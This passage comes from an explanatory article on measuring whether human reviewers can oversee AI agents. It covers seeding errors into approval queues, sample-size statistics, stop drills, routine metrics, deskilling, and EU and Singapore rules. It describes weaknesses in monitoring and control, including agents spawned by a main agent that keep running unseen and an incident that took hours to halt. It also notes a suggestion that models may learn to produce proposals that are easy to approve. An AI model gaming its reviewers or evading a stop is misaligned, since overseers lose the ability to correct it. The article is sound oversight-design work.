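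The harness then places these errors at random among real requests at each level of urgency, on the normal approval screen and during normal shifts. If a reviewer answers 60 requests a day and one in 50 is a planted error, collecting 40 results takes about seven weeks. This rate raises the share of wrong proposals from 5% to about 7%, so it should make reviewers only slightly more alert than usual. The false-alarm rate is the share of good proposals in the same stream that reviewers reject.

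A seeded emergency takes up minutes that a real one may need. For the most urgent level, the company can instead replay a busy night to one engineer while a colleague covers the real queue. The engineer will know that it is a drill, so the result will probably be optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues expect optimistic results whenever reviewers suspect a test. Reviewers may also recognize seeded errors, for example from a timestamp that doesn't match the logs. This seems to be a modest problem at airports. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one projected image in six, with a small effect on detection.

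Finally, the same reviewers check requests containing similar errors, with ample time and no other requests waiting. If they catch 90% of the errors this way but 75% at work, they need fewer requests or longer deadlines. If they catch 75% both times, more time won't help, but better evidence on the screen or more training is more likely to.

### How many errors a test needs

If reviewers catch a share $d$ of $n$ seeded errors, the margin of error is roughly

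$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

Catching 30 of 40 errors gives a detection rate of 75%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires testing with four times as many errors. The margin is wider if the results aren't independent, for example because one inattentive engineer answered half of the requests.

Comparing two catch rates requires more errors than estimating one. If reviewers catch 36 of 40 errors with ample time and 30 of 40 during normal work, the gap is 15 points with a margin of error of 16, so it could be due to chance. With 100 errors in each condition and the same rates, the margin falls to ten points.

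The formula fails when reviewers miss nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. The company can instead ask how high the true miss rate $m$ could be before a perfect score became very unlikely. For 60 errors,

$$(1-m)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 4.9\%$$

Reviewers who catch all 60 errors in a test could still have a long-run miss rate of one in twenty. After a perfect score, three divided by the number of errors in the test is roughly the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate.

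### Splitting the results

An overall rate of 75% can conceal a gate that fails in emergencies. These invented results add up to 30 of 40.

| Time available | Errors caught | Detection rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day or more | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| About an hour | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| Ten minutes or less | 2 of 8 | 25% | 7% to 59% |

Eight errors are too few to estimate the rate for urgent decisions precisely, but enough to show that it is well below the rate for slow ones. The average also depends on how many errors of each kind the engineers seeded, so the company could raise it to about 85% just by seeding one urgent error instead of eight.

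The analysis also needs to compare results from different points in the session. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and a test that seeded errors only in the first half hour would miss such a decline.

Whether people catch an error also depends on what happened just before it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left a defect which passed all the visible checks. When the task before had an obvious failure, participants caught and fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they did so in one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a message that reveals a seeded error probably makes the next one easier to catch. The harness should vary the gaps between errors and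 record how many requests have passed since the last warning.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing cannot replace testing them. In the same study, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect.

### Rehearsing the stop

Seeded errors test decisions, but a company also needs to know how quickly its staff can halt an agent. An engineer can have an agent restart test servers in a loop and record when the fault starts, when the warning goes out, when somebody opens it, when that person decides and when the last action ends.

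Timing each stage of oversight shows where the delay is. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Someone stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began. That review period made up almost 90% of the total time, so a faster alarm would have made little difference.

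Some drills should take place at night, when the person on duty has only a phone and no help from the engineer who built the system. They should also show whether that person feels free to stop the agent or calls a manager first. Stopping the main agent may not be enough, because agents it started can keep running unseen, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns. The drill ends only when those agents have also stopped and any half-finished work is in a safe state.

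At least one drill should include a burst of warnings. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that pace, they would need nearly two years to clear the backlog, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

The slowest drills matter more than the average because the loss grows for as long as the agent runs. Even if 20 drills in a row finish within the time limit, as many as 14% of real stops could still take too long.

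### Measurements to keep between tests

Checking routine records takes less work than running a test, and a sudden change in them can be a reason to run one. But none of these records measures the detection rate, and each can be misleading.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest request in the queue | Too few reviewers | A short queue looks healthy when people approve without reading |
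| Time spent on each request | Hurried checks | A long time looks careful when the reviewer left the window open |
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the agent or its reviewers | A high rate may mean good proposals or unread ones |
| Override rate (how often reviewers refuse or change a proposal) | Reviewers who rarely disagree | A fall looks like inattention when the agent has improved |
| Late answers | Deadlines that staff cannot meet | A fall looks like progress when reviewers click "approve" just in time |
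| Use of the fallback | Hours when nobody responds | Rare use looks safe when few emergencies have occurred |

The approval rate is especially weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose one proposal in twenty is wrong. A perfect reviewer approves 95% of proposals and catches every error. Someone who rejects one proposal in twenty at random also approves 95%, but catches only 5% of the errors on average.

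Time per request also needs careful interpretation. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Reviews may also be faster because the interface is better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

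Measurements are more informative in combination. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will aim at whatever the company measures. If a manager rewards overrides, reviewers can refuse good proposals to improve their figures. Companies can reduce that temptation by using the results to set workloads and training rather than pay.

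### Does relying on agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people practise it less and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared for the rare cases that need them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that models trained on the approvals of tired reviewers may learn to produce proposals that are easy to approve.

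Research on older kinds of automation supports the general worry, but the recent evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that reported a risk of deskilling among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, though other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but connectivity doesn't measure how well people find errors. Developers' complaints that reviewing an agent is stultifying are evidence of boredom, which a break might relieve. None of this work tracked how many errors people caught over months of reviewing agents.

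Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit only part of the argument. Participants who often delegated work to agents handled hidden defects no worse than those who seldom did. But advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. If oversight depends on skill in the underlying work, losing that skill would be dangerous. The study compared different people at one time, however, so it cannot show whether using agents causes people to lose skill.

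Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot improve at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of hidden defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their first results, although practice may explain some of the gain.

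A company can check for lost skill by repeating the ample-time test every year. A lower score on that test suggests that reviewers have lost skill, but if scores fall only under normal workload, the likely cause is too little time or fatigue. Each year's test needs about 200 seeded errors to reliably detect a drop from 90% to 80% in the share caught.

The countermeasures are easy enough to adopt before the evidence is settled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for people. For example, an engineer might diagnose one failed server a week without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks, and extra training for reviewers who miss seeded errors. They would separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. These ideas come largely from research on other kinds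 of work, so the company should use its own tests to check whether they help.

### What the rules require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the article as amended up to July 2026, the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

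Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum time for review and no detection rate. It implicitly requires enough time, since a reviewer with three seconds could hardly oversee anything "effectively", but each company has to work out how much. Reviewers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. This matters because the company using the system usually decides how many requests each reviewer gets.

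These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that manages an ordinary company's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

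Singapore's government launched its framework as guidance for organisations in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends regular audits of human oversight that track override rates and response times. It treats short response times as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue, and suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. But its section on oversight does not set a minimum review time or recommend comparing the time a reviewer needs with the time a decision allows.

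IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. This default suits the database deletion but not the account lock, which needs advance authorisation.

### When to change an agent's autonomy

If tests show that reviewers catch only a quarter of urgent errors, lowering the agent's limits or adding an automatic check or a second reviewer would be safer than sending reviewers more approval requests. More requests could lower the detection rate further, as in Turan's model of a tiring reviewer. A low detection rate is not a reason to remove the gate, because all the wrong proposals would then run.

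Tightening oversight should require less evidence than loosening it, because a needless restriction causes some delay, while a permission granted too early may lead to the loss of a database. The table applies this rule to the running example, with a minimum detection rate of 80%.

| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suspend a permission | One serious unauthorised action, or one failed stop drill |
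| Send each reviewer fewer requests | Seven or more misses in 20 seeded errors |
| Send each reviewer more requests | At least 55 of 60 seeded errors caught during a trial of the higher workload |
| Remove the midday gate on restarts | About 85 restart proposals in a row with none wrong |
| Remove the gate on database deletions | About 2,450 deletion proposals in a row with none wrong |

Reviewers who really catch 80% of errors would miss seven or more out of 20 about 9% of the time, so the company will sometimes cut workloads needlessly. If their catch rate has fallen to 50%, the rule detects the drop 94% of the time. The test for a heavier workload is deliberately hard, and reviewers who really catch 90% of errors would pass it less than half the time.

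The last two figures come from the cost of each gate. With the earlier costs and a two-minute wait, the restart gate pays for itself only if more than about 3.5% of proposals are wrong. Eighty-five correct proposals in a row are good evidence that the share is lower, since an agent that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 1% chance of such a run. For deletions, with a reviewer who stops 90% of wrong ones, the gate pays for itself if as few as 0.12% are wrong. A company that deletes five databases a month would need about 40 years to collect evidence that its agent is wrong less often than that, so it should keep the gate and make deletions easier to undo. In both cases someone has to check the proposals carefully, because a proposal can be wrong without anyone complaining.

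The count should start again when the model changes, even if the new one seems equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Once the company removes an approval gate, its staff no longer see each proposal before it runs. The company can remove the gate in stages, starting by letting one restart in ten run without approval. An engineer can then check a random sample afterwards. If the sample shows that more than 3.5% of restarts are wrong, the company should restore the midday gate.
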